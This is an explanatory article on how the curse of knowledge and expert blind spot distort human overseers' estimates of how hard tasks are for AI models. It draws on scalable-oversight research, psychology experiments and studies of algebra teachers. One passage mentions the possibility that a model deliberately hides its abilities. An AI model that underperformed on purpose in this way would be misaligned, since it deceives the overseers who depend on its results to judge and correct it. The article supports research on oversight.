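# The curse of knowledge in people who grade AI outputs

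## What is the curse of knowledge, and when must an overseer judge difficulty?

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how many others know it or could work it out. A lecturer who finds a proof obvious may expect the class to find it obvious too. Psychologists and economists have studied the bias for decades. More recently, researchers have asked whether it affects overseers, the people who rate, check or correct AI outputs. The question matters because overseers often have to guess how hard a task is before they decide what to do with the result.

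Suppose a chemist has ten minutes to rate a model's plan for making a drug molecule. The plan works backwards from the target to chemicals that a supplier sells, in about five steps, and every step looks like ordinary chemistry. The chemist has time to skim the whole plan or check one step closely. So the chemist must first decide whether the plan needs a careful check, which depends on how likely the model was to get it wrong.

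The chemist can tell little about this from the fact that the plan is complete. In *ReTRACE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several planning systems on 190 target molecules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, writing routes directly through a general-purpose agent, returned a route for 98.9% of the targets, but its route passed an audit of chemical validity for only 32.1% of them. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, working with specialised chemistry tools, returned a route for every target, and its first choice passed for 97.9%.

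Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named the bias in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), after finding that better-informed people could not ignore what they knew even when they would have earned more money by doing so. With this bias, the chemist would see the clever choice of bond to break and conclude that any competent planner would have seen it.

The narrower term "expert blind spot" refers to an expert's failure to see which parts of a subject learners find hard. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, give practice as one reason. Novices work through a procedure in deliberate steps and can recall them afterwards, while practiced experts do much of it automatically and remember less of what it involved.

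Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome or answer as more predictable once one knows it, and it affects even people's memories of their own opinions. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a study in which people estimated the odds of various results of President Nixon's upcoming visit to the USSR. After they learned how the visit had gone, they remembered their estimates as closer to the actual results than they had been.

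Overseers' judgements influence a model through training. A developer collects many ratings, often choices between two answers to the same request, and trains a second model to predict them. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly, so a systematic error in the ratings can become a systematic error in the original model. This concern is behind *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute.

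Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several, including debates between models before a weaker judge and schemes that split a hard evaluation into parts a person can handle. Definitions of the underlying problem have shifted. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a 2016 definition about using limited human oversight effectively. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) focuses instead on AI systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of what a task requires.

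The older wording is about limited attention, and the newer one is about limited ability. Bodkin and colleagues expect attention to run out first, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Overseers who are short of time need difficulty estimates to choose what to check, and those who are short of skill need them to notice that a task is too hard for them.

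### Three judgements that are easy to confuse

The chemist can ask whether this route would work in the laboratory, how likely the model was to fail at planning it, and how much effort it takes to check the route. People easily confuse these three questions, as in "I can follow every step, so this was a simple task, so the plan is probably right."

The odds of success beforehand don't settle whether this plan is right, because a model can get a hard task right and an easy one wrong. Experts also sometimes disagree about whether an output is right. For *FREA* (2026), a benchmark of whether chemical reactions are feasible, two chemists judged reactions independently and agreed 77.9% of the time before they reviewed the cases together. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

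A task's solving difficulty is the share of a stated group of solvers, human or model, that fails it. The group must be stated because a step that is routine for an industrial chemist may be too hard for nearly every undergraduate. For models, one can measure solving difficulty directly. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models attempt each problem 64 times and averaged their success rates. One minus that average is the problem's solving difficulty for those models.

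The chemist usually has no such table and instead thinks of how hard they or their colleagues would have found the planning. That is a fair substitute only if difficulty concordance is high, meaning that the model fails more often on the items people find harder. A more basic obstacle is that an overseer with a finished plan often can't see the false starts behind it. Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025), in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, observe a similar disadvantage in people who predict someone else's memory, because they lack access to that person's private cues, such as how hard an answer was to retrieve.

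Checking difficulty is how much time and skill a person needs to tell whether a finished answer is right. It can differ greatly from solving difficulty. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long search to solve but is quick to check against the rules. Computer code can be harder to check than to write, since a programmer may write it quickly but then need a full security audit to show that it has no vulnerabilities.

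Checking a mathematical proof can take much longer than a model takes to write it. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators went step by step through 200 solutions that leading models of 2025 had written to olympiad-level problems. This took more than 500 hours, including review rounds, or an average of at least two and a half hours per solution, even though the annotators had the official solutions. One of the models needed at most 15 minutes to write a solution. Partly correct solutions were common and misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. A chemist who spot-checks one good step in a synthesis plan could likewise miss errors in the others.

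The two kinds of difficulty are still related. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine datasets and found that models were generally better at checking the kinds of tasks they were better at solving. Zhou and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising correct answers on harder problems. Their success at rejecting wrong answers had no predictable relation to difficulty, but wrong answers were harder to detect when stronger models had written them. People may check differently from models, but if the pattern holds for them, an overseer who knows only that a task was easy can infer little about how easy a mistake in it would be to notice.

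### Where a sense of difficulty enters the work

An overseer must judge difficulty most obviously when choosing which outputs to check. The chemist doesn't have time to check every plan and would like to focus on those most likely to contain an error, so has to estimate how hard each one was for the model to get right. Sometimes a better signal is available than the chemist's own impression. Xie and colleagues traced steps in their routes back to five prediction programs. Steps suggested by only one program failed the audit 28.6% of the time, while 98.2% of steps suggested by two programs passed.

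How long an overseer should spend checking a plan depends mostly on how hard it is to check. An overseer who underestimates the difficulty stops before reaching the flaw, and one who overestimates it has less time for the next plan. *Calibration Research* describes the same two errors in students, who stop studying too early or continue too long when they misjudge what they know.

An overseer must also judge difficulty when deciding whom to ask. A chemist who believes they can judge a step alone will not send it to a colleague who works with enzymes. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to combine partial judgements from specialists on tasks that no single expert could handle. Someone still has to recognise such tasks, and a person who finds the answer obvious is poorly placed to do so.

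Perceived difficulty also affects how an overseer interprets a failure. If a model fails at a task that looks trivial, the overseer may suspect that a tool is broken, that the model was careless, or even that it is hiding its abilities. The same failure seems excusable on a task that looks hard. An overseer who misjudges the difficulty may therefore search for a nonexistent fault or excuse a real one.

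Finally, developers need difficulty estimates to decide which tasks to train on. In training by trial and reward, a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, because every attempt earns the same score. Developers therefore look for tasks in between. They can measure difficulty by running the model, but people also judge it themselves. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) describes a test whose tasks were rated for difficulty from 1 to 5 by three medicinal chemists, with the hardest level meant to challenge an experienced chemist. Such ratings reflect what chemists find hard, or what they think other chemists would find hard.

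### Calibration and resolution

Estimates of difficulty can be wrong in two independent ways. They can be poorly calibrated, which means they are too high or too low on average. They can also have poor resolution, which means they don't reliably rank harder items above easier ones.

Suppose two judges estimate what percentage of solvers will succeed at each of five tasks. A judge whose estimate is too high thinks the task is easier than it is, which is the error we would expect from the curse of knowledge.

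| Task | Solvers who succeed | Judge A's estimate | Judge B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Judge A's estimates are 20 points too high on every task, but they rank the tasks perfectly and have a correlation of 1 with the true figures. Judge B's estimates are exactly right on average, but their correlation with the true figures is 0 because B can't tell which tasks are hard.

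If there is time to check only two tasks, Judge A picks tasks 4 and 5, which are the hardest. Judge B picks tasks 4 and 1, spending half the time on the easiest task and leaving the hardest unchecked. But under a fixed rule to check every task that fewer than half of solvers get right, Judge A wrongly skips task 3. Anyone who knows about A's bias can correct for it by subtracting 20 points from A's estimates, but no single correction would fix B's.

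So it matters a good deal whether the curse of knowledge damages people's calibration or their ability to tell harder questions from easier ones. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, note that most earlier research looked only at calibration. In their first experiment, people who studied trivia answers over three rounds got worse at both. Their estimates of how many others would know the answers went from 9 points too high to 12, and the correlation between those estimates and true difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

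### Four positions an overseer may be in

The information an overseer can use to judge difficulty depends on what they could have done without the model. Some overseers could do the task themselves. A chemist who has designed dozens of similar routes knows from experience where they tend to fail, which should help. But the same experience may give the chemist an expert blind spot, because people stop noticing steps that have become automatic.

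Other overseers have the answer because someone gave it to them. Graders, who score outputs, often compare them with a reference answer, as the proof annotators in the study by Pandit and colleagues did. This situation is the closest to the laboratory experiments on the curse of knowledge, since the overseer sees the solution but not the search for it. Overseers can also receive this kind of information without noticing. A chemist who knows that a step comes from a published synthesis also knows that it worked. For *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), the researchers mixed published and AI-proposed steps and hid the source from the chemists who scored them.

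A third group could not have found the answer but can tell whether it is right, as with a completed Sudoku or a program that comes with a reliable test. They may be good at judging how hard the answer is to check. But they have no experience of searching for it, so a quick, successful check could easily make them underestimate how hard the problem was to solve.

Some overseers can neither do the task nor check the result. They have to rely on how the answer reads or on help from other people and models. The risk is deference, meaning that they accept the model's answer because it is the model's, without an independent check. In its 2022 experiment, Anthropic studied people near this position, using question-answering tasks chosen because specialists succeed at them and unaided people do not. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant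 alone, and better than they did unaided. People in this position know too little for the curse of knowledge to affect them much, at least until the model explains its answer and the answer starts to look obvious.

The chemist with ten minutes may be in several of these positions at once. The chemist might have been able to design the first two steps of the plan, can look up the starting materials in a supplier's catalogue in a minute, and may never have used the enzyme that the fourth step relies on.

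## Does knowing the answer make people underestimate how hard a task is for others?

In most laboratory experiments, knowing the answer makes people underestimate how hard a task is for others, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. People also often underestimate difficulty when they don't know the answer. Experimenters typically give the answer to some people, withhold it from others, and ask both groups to predict how well a third group would do without it.

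### Knowing how things turned out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran an early experiment on this in 1975. As *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes it, participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and some also learned that it had ended in a military stalemate. They then estimated how likely a peer who didn't know the ending would be to predict each of several outcomes. Those who knew about the stalemate thought their peers were more likely to predict a stalemate than the other participants did.

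This comparison shows that learning the ending changed people's estimates. Showing that it made the estimates worse also requires knowing what uninformed people predict. Camerer and colleagues collected those predictions first. They gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979 and an analyst's view of the prospects for 1980. The students earned a dollar for each forecast within 10% of a company's true 1980 earnings. Later, other students saw the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in, and had to estimate the first group's average prediction. The true earnings didn't help with this, so an ideal estimator would have ignored them.

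The researchers expressed the bias as a weight, *w*:

estimate = *w* × true earnings + (1 − *w*) × average forecast

An estimator with a *w* of 0 ignores the true earnings, and one with a *w* of 1 assumes the forecasters knew them. Suppose the forecasters predicted $3.40 a share on average and the company earned $3.60. An estimator who guesses that the average forecast was $3.50 has a *w* of 0.5.

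The estimators were biased toward the true earnings, even though they also earned a dollar for each accurate answer. Thirteen of them learned the correct average after each guess, but they were no less biased than the 19 who did not. The bias in this task came from knowing the true earnings, since another 31 students who made the same estimates without seeing them erred randomly on both sides of the correct average.

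One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how this could happen. In its report, the company mentioned that an acquisition had lowered 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. Someone who knows the second figure can easily treat the acquisition remark as the vital clue and assume that every forecaster would have added 30 cents, although to a forecaster it was one remark among many. A chemist with a reference answer might likewise see only the features of a target molecule that point to the right first step.

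Camerer and colleagues also tested whether a market would correct the bias. Two groups of nine students, who knew the true earnings, traded an asset that paid out the forecasters' average prediction. After trading, the students' own estimates showed about half as much bias as those of people who had worked alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The researchers think the less biased traders had some idea that they were less biased and traded more, so others could learn from their bids. The evidence for this is modest, since traders who were less biased than the median made 55.8% of bids, offers and acceptances, compared with 50% in an even split. An overseer who works alone doesn't have market prices to learn from.

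### Puzzles and hidden changes

In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) ran three experiments with university students to test whether people realise that knowing an answer can hurt their predictions of others' performance.

The first study used puzzles that depend on a single insight. Fourteen students had ten minutes to try to solve one, with a payment that started at $6 and fell by a cent a second. Another 99 students saw the puzzle and predicted how long a randomly chosen solver would take. About half of these 99 also saw the solution.

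Only 6 of the 14 solvers succeeded. Solvers spent 422 seconds on average, including those who ran out of time. Predictors who didn't know the solution expected 281 seconds, and those who did expected 216. Knowing the solution therefore made predictions 65 seconds worse, but predictors who didn't know it still underestimated the time by 141 seconds, about two-thirds of the informed group's error.

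A more general optimism about time may explain part of this. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, write that people tend to underestimate how long their own future tasks will take, possibly because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. The predictors in the puzzle study may also have had a fair idea of how quickly a successful person finds the insight, but not allowed for how many people never find it. If the eight unsuccessful solvers each used the full ten minutes, the six successful ones must have averaged about 185 seconds, and both groups of predictors guessed more than that.

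The payment rule makes the size of the error hard to interpret. Predictors earned a cent for each second they predicted, but nothing if they predicted more time than the solver took. This didn't reward them for stating the average time they expected. Someone who expected about 400 seconds might say 300 to be safe. But so many solvers failed that the most profitable guess was the full 600 seconds, which only six predictors made. Both groups faced the same rule, so the 65-second gap between them is better evidence than either group's distance from 422 seconds. The 422 figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 14 people. Its standard error is about 63 seconds, nearly as large as the gap.

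Another 53 students, the choosers, decided whether to tie their own pay to a random predictor who knew the solution or to one who didn't. They expected informed predictors to earn more ($3.43 against $2.77), and 33 of them (62%) picked an informed one. Informed predictors actually earned less, averaging $1.46 against $1.77. Some of this evidence is weak, since a majority of that size could arise by chance about one time in ten and the earnings gap had a p-value of 0.07. But the choosers' expectations were clearly in the wrong direction. If developers also expect informed people to predict better, they may ask someone who knows the answer how hard a question is, when someone who had just tried it would judge this better.

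In the second experiment, sixty-six students watched short clips that switched back and forth between two nearly identical pictures, with a white flash between them. In one pair, the shadow of a helicopter disappeared. Such changes are surprisingly hard to spot until someone points them out, after which they are hard to miss. The students estimated what percentage of uninformed classmates would spot each change, and earned $10 for an estimate within two percentage points or $5 for one within five.

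When the experimenters didn't reveal the change, 20% of students spotted it, and the average estimate of that share was 30%. When they did reveal it, the average estimate was 58%. Most of the overestimate in this experiment therefore came from knowing the change. Each student went through both conditions, with different clips, so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups of students being alike.

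Thirteen of the uninformed students found the change for themselves. Although they had just searched for it, their average estimate was 63%, higher than that of students who had received the answer. The 53 who failed to find it guessed 22%, which was almost exactly right. Thirteen people is a small sample, and they may simply have assumed that others were like them. Still, the result matters for overseers who could do a task unaided, because it provides no evidence that solving a problem oneself protects against the bias.

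For one of the clips, students could open an envelope that revealed the change by giving up a 50-cent bonus. Nineteen of the 66 did. They estimated that 55% of classmates would see the change, and none of them earned anything for accuracy. The 47 who left the envelope closed estimated 35% and earned $1.49 on average. Some students may have inferred from the price that the information was worth having. Only 1 of the 21 students who faced this choice on their first clip opened the envelope, compared with 18 of the other 45.

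The third experiment tested whether people learn to avoid informed predictors. In each of six rounds, 59 new students chose whether to draw a random guess from people who had known about the change or from people who had not. They received what the original guesser had earned, minus a 10-cent fee if they chose an informed guess. Informed guesses earned an average of 40 cents before the fee, and uninformed ones $1.17. From the third round on, the students also saw the true percentage of people who had spotted the change. The share who chose informed guesses then fell from 32% to 19% by the last round.

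This looks more encouraging than the result in Camerer and colleagues, where feedback made no difference. But the students in the third experiment learned which people to trust, while the people estimating company earnings had to correct their own judgement, as did participants in later trials of feedback and warnings.

### Experts predicting beginners

The participants in these experiments had known the answer for a few minutes at most, whereas experts build up their knowledge over years and may no longer remember learning it. Loewenstein and colleagues report that in a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, experts were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would take to learn the basics of a telephone device.

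Like Nathan and colleagues, Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point to skills becoming automatic, an explanation that fits this result. They add that greater expertise can make a person a worse teacher.

Hinds's comparison suggests that the best judge of difficulty might be someone who knows the task but learned it recently. But it can't show that the experts' knowledge misled them. People with intermediate experience also differ from experts in other ways, and they probably remember being beginners more clearly. Experimenters can't randomly assign ten years of practice the way they can assign who sees a puzzle's solution. Studies that ask teachers to rank algebra problems by difficulty have the same limitation.

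### Why knowledge might distort the estimate

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and they disagree about which matters most.

One explanation is that people fail to suppress what they know. On this account, they automatically start from their own perspective and then adjust toward the other person's, but stop too early because adjusting takes effort. The estimates in Camerer and colleagues fit this explanation, since they lay between the average forecast and the true earnings.

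Another explanation is that people mistake how easily an answer comes to mind for how easy the task is. Someone who has just seen the answer recalls it quickly, so the question itself seems easy. One example is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 tapping experiment, which Loewenstein and colleagues recount. People tapped out the rhythm of a well-known tune and thought that listeners would find it obvious, but the listeners rarely found it easy to identify.

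In 1996, Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby distinguished between judging a question's difficulty from subjective experience and judging it by analysis. A person using experience tries the question and notices how it went, while a person using analysis reasons about what makes such questions hard. Tullis and Feder cite this work as evidence that people's theories about difficulty may predict other people's knowledge less well than their own experience does. If so, setting that experience aside would make their predictions worse.

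The remaining explanation is that learning an answer destroys useful cues. Before I learn who painted a certain picture, I can use my own difficulty in answering to estimate how others will do. If I don't know, many of them probably don't either. Once I have learned the answer, I can produce it instantly, as I can every other answer I have learned. I can then no longer use my own success to tell easy questions from hard ones, and I may have nothing better to go on.

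These accounts imply different remedies. If people fail to suppress their knowledge, they should judge difficulty better when they rely on it less. If they lack cues, they need information about what others find hard, and relying less on their own experience could leave them guessing.

People seem to project what they know onto others more readily than what they don't know, so simple egocentrism, the assumption that others are like oneself, can't be the whole explanation. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five judged whether a puppet knew what was inside some toys. Children who had seen inside the toys overestimated the puppet's knowledge, but those who hadn't did not overestimate its ignorance. Similarly, the students who missed the changes in the clips made estimates that were close to the truth.

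The same review predicts that two or more mechanisms work together, and that the importance of each varies with age. In one task, people first saw a clear picture and then estimated when a peer would recognise a blurred version of it as it sharpened. Preschool children and older adults showed more bias on this task than older children and younger adults.

### What happens as people learn

Tullis and Feder set out to separate the explanations by tracking people as they learned. Their participants were university students who worked through 40 trivia questions. Another 100 students had already answered the same questions without help, so the researchers knew how hard each one was. Success rates ranged from 2% to 89%, with an average of 44%.

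In the first experiment, in which three rounds of study worsened both calibration and resolution, the 131 participants answered each question, saw the correct answer, and then gave their estimate. Their own accuracy rose from 43% to 88%. Their estimates became slightly worse between the first and third rounds, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.28 for calibration and 0.34 for resolution.

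To find out why, the researchers used the lens model, a way of comparing how informative a cue is with how much a person relies on it. They looked at two cues: whether the participant had answered correctly, and how long they took. They then calculated two weights for each participant:

- Cue validity is how strongly the participant's own accuracy and speed predict the true difficulty of the questions.
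- Cue use is how strongly the same accuracy and speed predict the participant's estimates of difficulty.

If cue use is higher than validity, the person relies on their own experience more than they should. If people fail to suppress what they know, this gap should grow as they learn, because they keep relying on their experience even as it becomes less informative about how hard the task is for others.

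The gap between how much participants relied on their own experience (cue use) and how well that experience predicted difficulty for others (validity) shrank. In the researchers' fitted model, cue use fell from about 0.57 in the first round to 0.30 in the third, while validity fell from about 0.48 to 0.29. Participants' estimates got worse even though they had relied on their experience too much at the start and by the end relied on it about as much as its validity justified.

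A related measure helps to explain this. It compares how a person weighs the two cues with the best possible weighting, and it fell from 0.94 to 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. Participants relied less on their own experience without replacing it with better evidence, and their estimates became noisier.

In the second experiment, the researchers withheld the answers to a random half of the questions. Participants' accuracy on these questions stayed at about 37%, and their estimates were within about one percentage point of the truth on average in every round. For the questions with answers, the fitted overestimate grew from about 6 points to about 10. This is strong evidence that knowing the answer caused the overestimates, since the same people saw both kinds of question in the same session.

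Resolution, by contrast, declined slightly over the three rounds whether or not participants saw the answers (*d* = 0.19 in both cases), so repetition alone seems to have been enough to lower it. But the evidence for any decline was weak. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, didn't favour an effect.

More surprisingly, participants ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately when they had the answers. The correlation between their estimates and the true difficulty was about 0.1 higher than when they didn't. Loewenstein and colleagues give a reason to expect this from trivia. If the answer is a name you have never heard of, you can tell that few people will know it. Seeing the solution to an insight puzzle has the opposite effect, because the solution looks obvious and the puzzle then seems easier than it was. For this reason,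 they warn against generalising from their own puzzles and clips.

So a reference answer can damage calibration and improve resolution at the same time. The net effect could be good for an overseer who only has to decide which outputs to check first, depending on the task. A grader learns something about the difficulty of a factual question by seeing that its answer is obscure, but a chemist may learn less about a problem's difficulty by seeing a clever choice of bond to break.

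In the third experiment, participants saw each question, with or without its answer, and made their estimate without first answering the question themselves. Seeing the answer still raised their estimates by 6 or 7 percentage points and improved their resolution. But neither calibration nor resolution changed significantly over the rounds, even though participants were learning. The researchers suspected that answering a question draws people's attention to their own ability, and that they rely on it less when they don't answer first.

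The fourth experiment tested this directly with 352 participants. Each participant first studied ten of the questions once, ten twice and ten three times, and didn't study the remaining ten. This uneven practice made participants' own knowledge a poor guide to what others would know. Half of the participants then answered each question before estimating its difficulty, and the others gave all their estimates first.

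| | Answered first | Estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Cue validity | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Cue use | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Resolution | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Participants who estimated first relied less on their own knowledge (*d* = 0.44), but they were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder conclude that people become worse at this mainly because they lack good cues about other people, not because they fail to suppress their own knowledge or misread how easy a question feels.

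I̶t is a good argument, but it has two gaps.

The change in procedure removed only part of the excess reliance. Cue use still exceeded validity by 0.13 among those who estimated first, compared with 0.21 among the others, so a larger reduction might have helped. The conclusion also applies only to resolution, not calibration. The researchers say they can't tell from their data why calibration gets worse, and the curse of knowledge usually refers to overestimating what others know, which is a calibration error. Estimating first did help a little with that error. Both groups overestimated more for questions they had studied three times than for those they hadn't studied, but the difference was somewhat smaller among those who estimated first.

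People outside the laboratory may also underestimate difficulty more than these participants did. The participants knew they had learned the answers minutes earlier, so they could discount that knowledge. Tullis and Feder point out that this is harder when people have to work out which parts of their knowledge are unusual. A chemist who learned a reaction 15 years ago may not remember a time when it wasn't obvious.

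### How large is the effect?

The share of the error that comes from knowing the answer varies widely by task. The trivia figures below are approximate and come from the third round of the experiment in which participants saw only half of the answers.

| What people estimated | True figure | Estimate without the answer | Estimate with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to solve a puzzle (Loewenstein and colleagues) | 422 seconds | 281 seconds | 216 seconds |
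| Share who spot a hidden change (Loewenstein and colleagues) | 20% | 30% | 58% |
| Share who know a trivia answer (Tullis and Feder) | 44% | 45% | 54% |

Knowing the answer accounted for about a third of the informed group's total error on the puzzles, nearly three-quarters on the hidden changes, and almost all of it on the trivia questions. Withholding the answer from a judge would therefore have removed nearly all of the bias on trivia but left most of it on the puzzles. The trivia error was, however, much the smaller of the two errors measured in percentage points, at about 10 compared with 38.

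Standardised effect sizes vary just as widely. Tullis and Feder found values of *d* from 0.38 to over 1 in related earlier work when planning their study. In their own study, two more rounds of practice with answers that people had already seen worsened calibration by *d* = 0.28, but the difference between questions studied three times and questions never studied was about 1. Most of the harm seems to come from first learning the answer.

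The sharpest dispute concerns a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, described in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*. Adults read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. While she is away, someone moves it. Some participants learned that the violin was now in a red container, and others only that it was in a different one. Both groups then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each of the four containers. Both had enough information to see that she had no reason to look anywhere but the blue one. But participants who knew the violin was in the red container thought she was less likely to look in the blue one than the other group did.

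Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt re-examined this effect in 2014 and arrived at a smaller estimate. Their result doesn't directly reduce the estimates for puzzles, clips or trivia, because predicting where someone will look is different from predicting whether they can solve a problem. But it is a reason to be cautious about any effect that rests on a single modest experiment, since early studies with striking results are more likely to attract attention and may overstate the true size. The 65-second difference on the puzzles may be overstated in this way, since it comes from 99 predictors and has a p-value of 0.03. The evidence from the clips and the trivia questions is much stronger. In the clips, the same 66 people raised their estimates by an average of 28 points when they knew the answer, and the overestimates on trivia appeared in several experiments, the largest with 352 participants.

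## How well do teachers and examiners judge what students find hard?

Teachers can usually tell which of their students will do well on a test, but they are worse at telling which problems those students will find hard. In the best-known studies, on school algebra, high school teachers predicted difficulty less accurately than middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics. Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, teachers have watched many learners struggle with the material, which ought to help them judge what is hard.

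### Story problems and equations

A waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90. How much does he earn per hour? This problem can also take the form of a "word equation" about an unnamed number, or an ordinary equation, 6x + 66 = 81.90. Each of the three forms also has an arithmetic version, in which the unknown comes at the end, such as (81.90 − 66) / 6 = x.

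Kenneth Koedinger and Mitchell Nathan gave problems of all six types to students at an urban high school who were taking first-year algebra or had finished it a year earlier. They tested a second group the following year. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, report how often the students were right:

| | Story | Word equation | Equation |
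|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first year (76 students) | 73% | 67% | 53% |
| Algebra, first year | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Arithmetic, second year (171 students) | 80% | 74% | 56% |
| Algebra, second year | 60% | 48% | 29% |

In both years, students solved story problems more often than the matching equations. They even did slightly better on algebra stories than on arithmetic equations.

Their written work helps explain why. Students worked backwards on more than half of the algebra stories. In Ted's case, they would subtract the tips and divide what was left by 6, without writing an equation. Working backwards or guessing and checking gave the right answer about 70% of the time, compared with only about half the time for manipulating symbols. Students left 30% of the algebra equations blank, more than twice the rate for any other type of problem.

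Many teachers expected the opposite. Nathan and Koedinger asked 67 teachers of grades 7 to 12 to rank 12 such problems from easiest to hardest for their students. Most (84%) correctly ranked arithmetic as easier than algebra. But 49% consistently ranked equations as easier than stories, and only 12% consistently ranked equations as harder than both kinds of verbal problem. Education researchers did somewhat better. Among 35 members of an online discussion group on algebra teaching, 23% consistently ranked equations as hardest.

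The teachers' average ranking was very close to the order in which two textbook series introduced the problems. The six types of problem make 15 pairs, and the teachers ordered 14 of them the same way as the textbooks. That gives a Kendall's tau of 0.87, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

It is less clear how well the teachers' rankings matched the students' results. Nathan and Koedinger report a tau of 0.61, apparently calculated over the 12 separate problems. But the teachers' average ranking of the six problem types puts only 8 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the success rates in the table for the first year, and 9 for the second. The resulting taus are 0.07 and 0.20, little better than guessing.

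In a larger study, *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (2000), Nathan and Koedinger had 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers rank the problems. Middle school teachers predicted most accurately and high school teachers least accurately. Nathan and colleagues report a tau of 0.73 between the 30 middle school teachers' ranking and student performance, which means that 13 of the 15 pairs were in the right order. For the 39 high school teachers, tau was 0.

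High school teachers thought equations would be easiest because they were already "pure math", while students would have to understand a story problem and translate it into an equation before solving it. Middle school teachers thought students were likely to invent their own methods that didn't need symbols, as many of the tested students had.

### Is mathematical knowledge to blame?

Nathan and Koedinger suspect that high school teachers' extensive training in mathematics gives them an expert blind spot. Someone who reads equations fluently may forget that this is a skill, and so see only the extra words in a story problem. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison between schools is weak evidence for it.

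Teachers ranked the problems for their own students, and middle and high school teachers have different students. The tested students were mostly ninth graders who had studied algebra for about a year. A middle school teacher may have been thinking of 12-year-olds who had barely seen an equation with an unknown in it. That teacher would have had good reason to rank equations as hardest, whatever the teacher's own training. High school teachers may have had older students and harder problems in mind. Koedinger points out in *Learning Science and Technology to Understand Your Domain and Improve Student Learning* that symbols do help with more complex problems, such as finding the original price of a pair of jeans that cost $38.24 after a 15% discount, where the unknown appears twice in the equation.

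Textbooks could also have produced the error. The 67 teachers' school district used two series, and both introduced arithmetic in symbols, then applied it to stories, and then did the same for algebra. A teacher who had taught from these books for years might come to assume that whatever they taught later was harder, even if the teacher knew little advanced mathematics. The textbook writers may have had a blind spot too, but the teachers would then have picked up the error from the books rather than from their own expertise.

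Trainee teachers are a better test because most have not yet taught from any textbook. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003), Nathan and Anthony Petrosino had 48 trainees rank the same kinds of problem. Those with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, regardless of their training programme or what they planned to teach.

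Lo (2006) measured this difference in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*. Among 16 trainees who had completed calculus or more, individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with a strict textbook order, in which arithmetic comes before algebra and equations come before words. Among 13 who had not completed pre-calculus, the average was 0.48. A high correlation suggests poor accuracy, because a ranking that followed the textbook order exactly would put only 7 or 8 of the 15 pairs in the right order for the students in the table.

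Lo repeated the study with 40 trainees and measured their knowledge with an algebra test instead of counting courses. The rankings of 18 of the 20 highest scorers were statistically compatible with the textbook order, compared with 11 of the 20 lowest scorers. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. But the two halves also differed in the level they were preparing to teach. The top half included 13 of the 18 trainees preparing to teach mathematics in secondary schools and 7 of the 22 preparing for elementary schools. Advanced knowledge also can't be the only source of the error, since more than half of the low scorers fitted the textbook order too. All the trainees had studied algebra at school, presumably with similar books.

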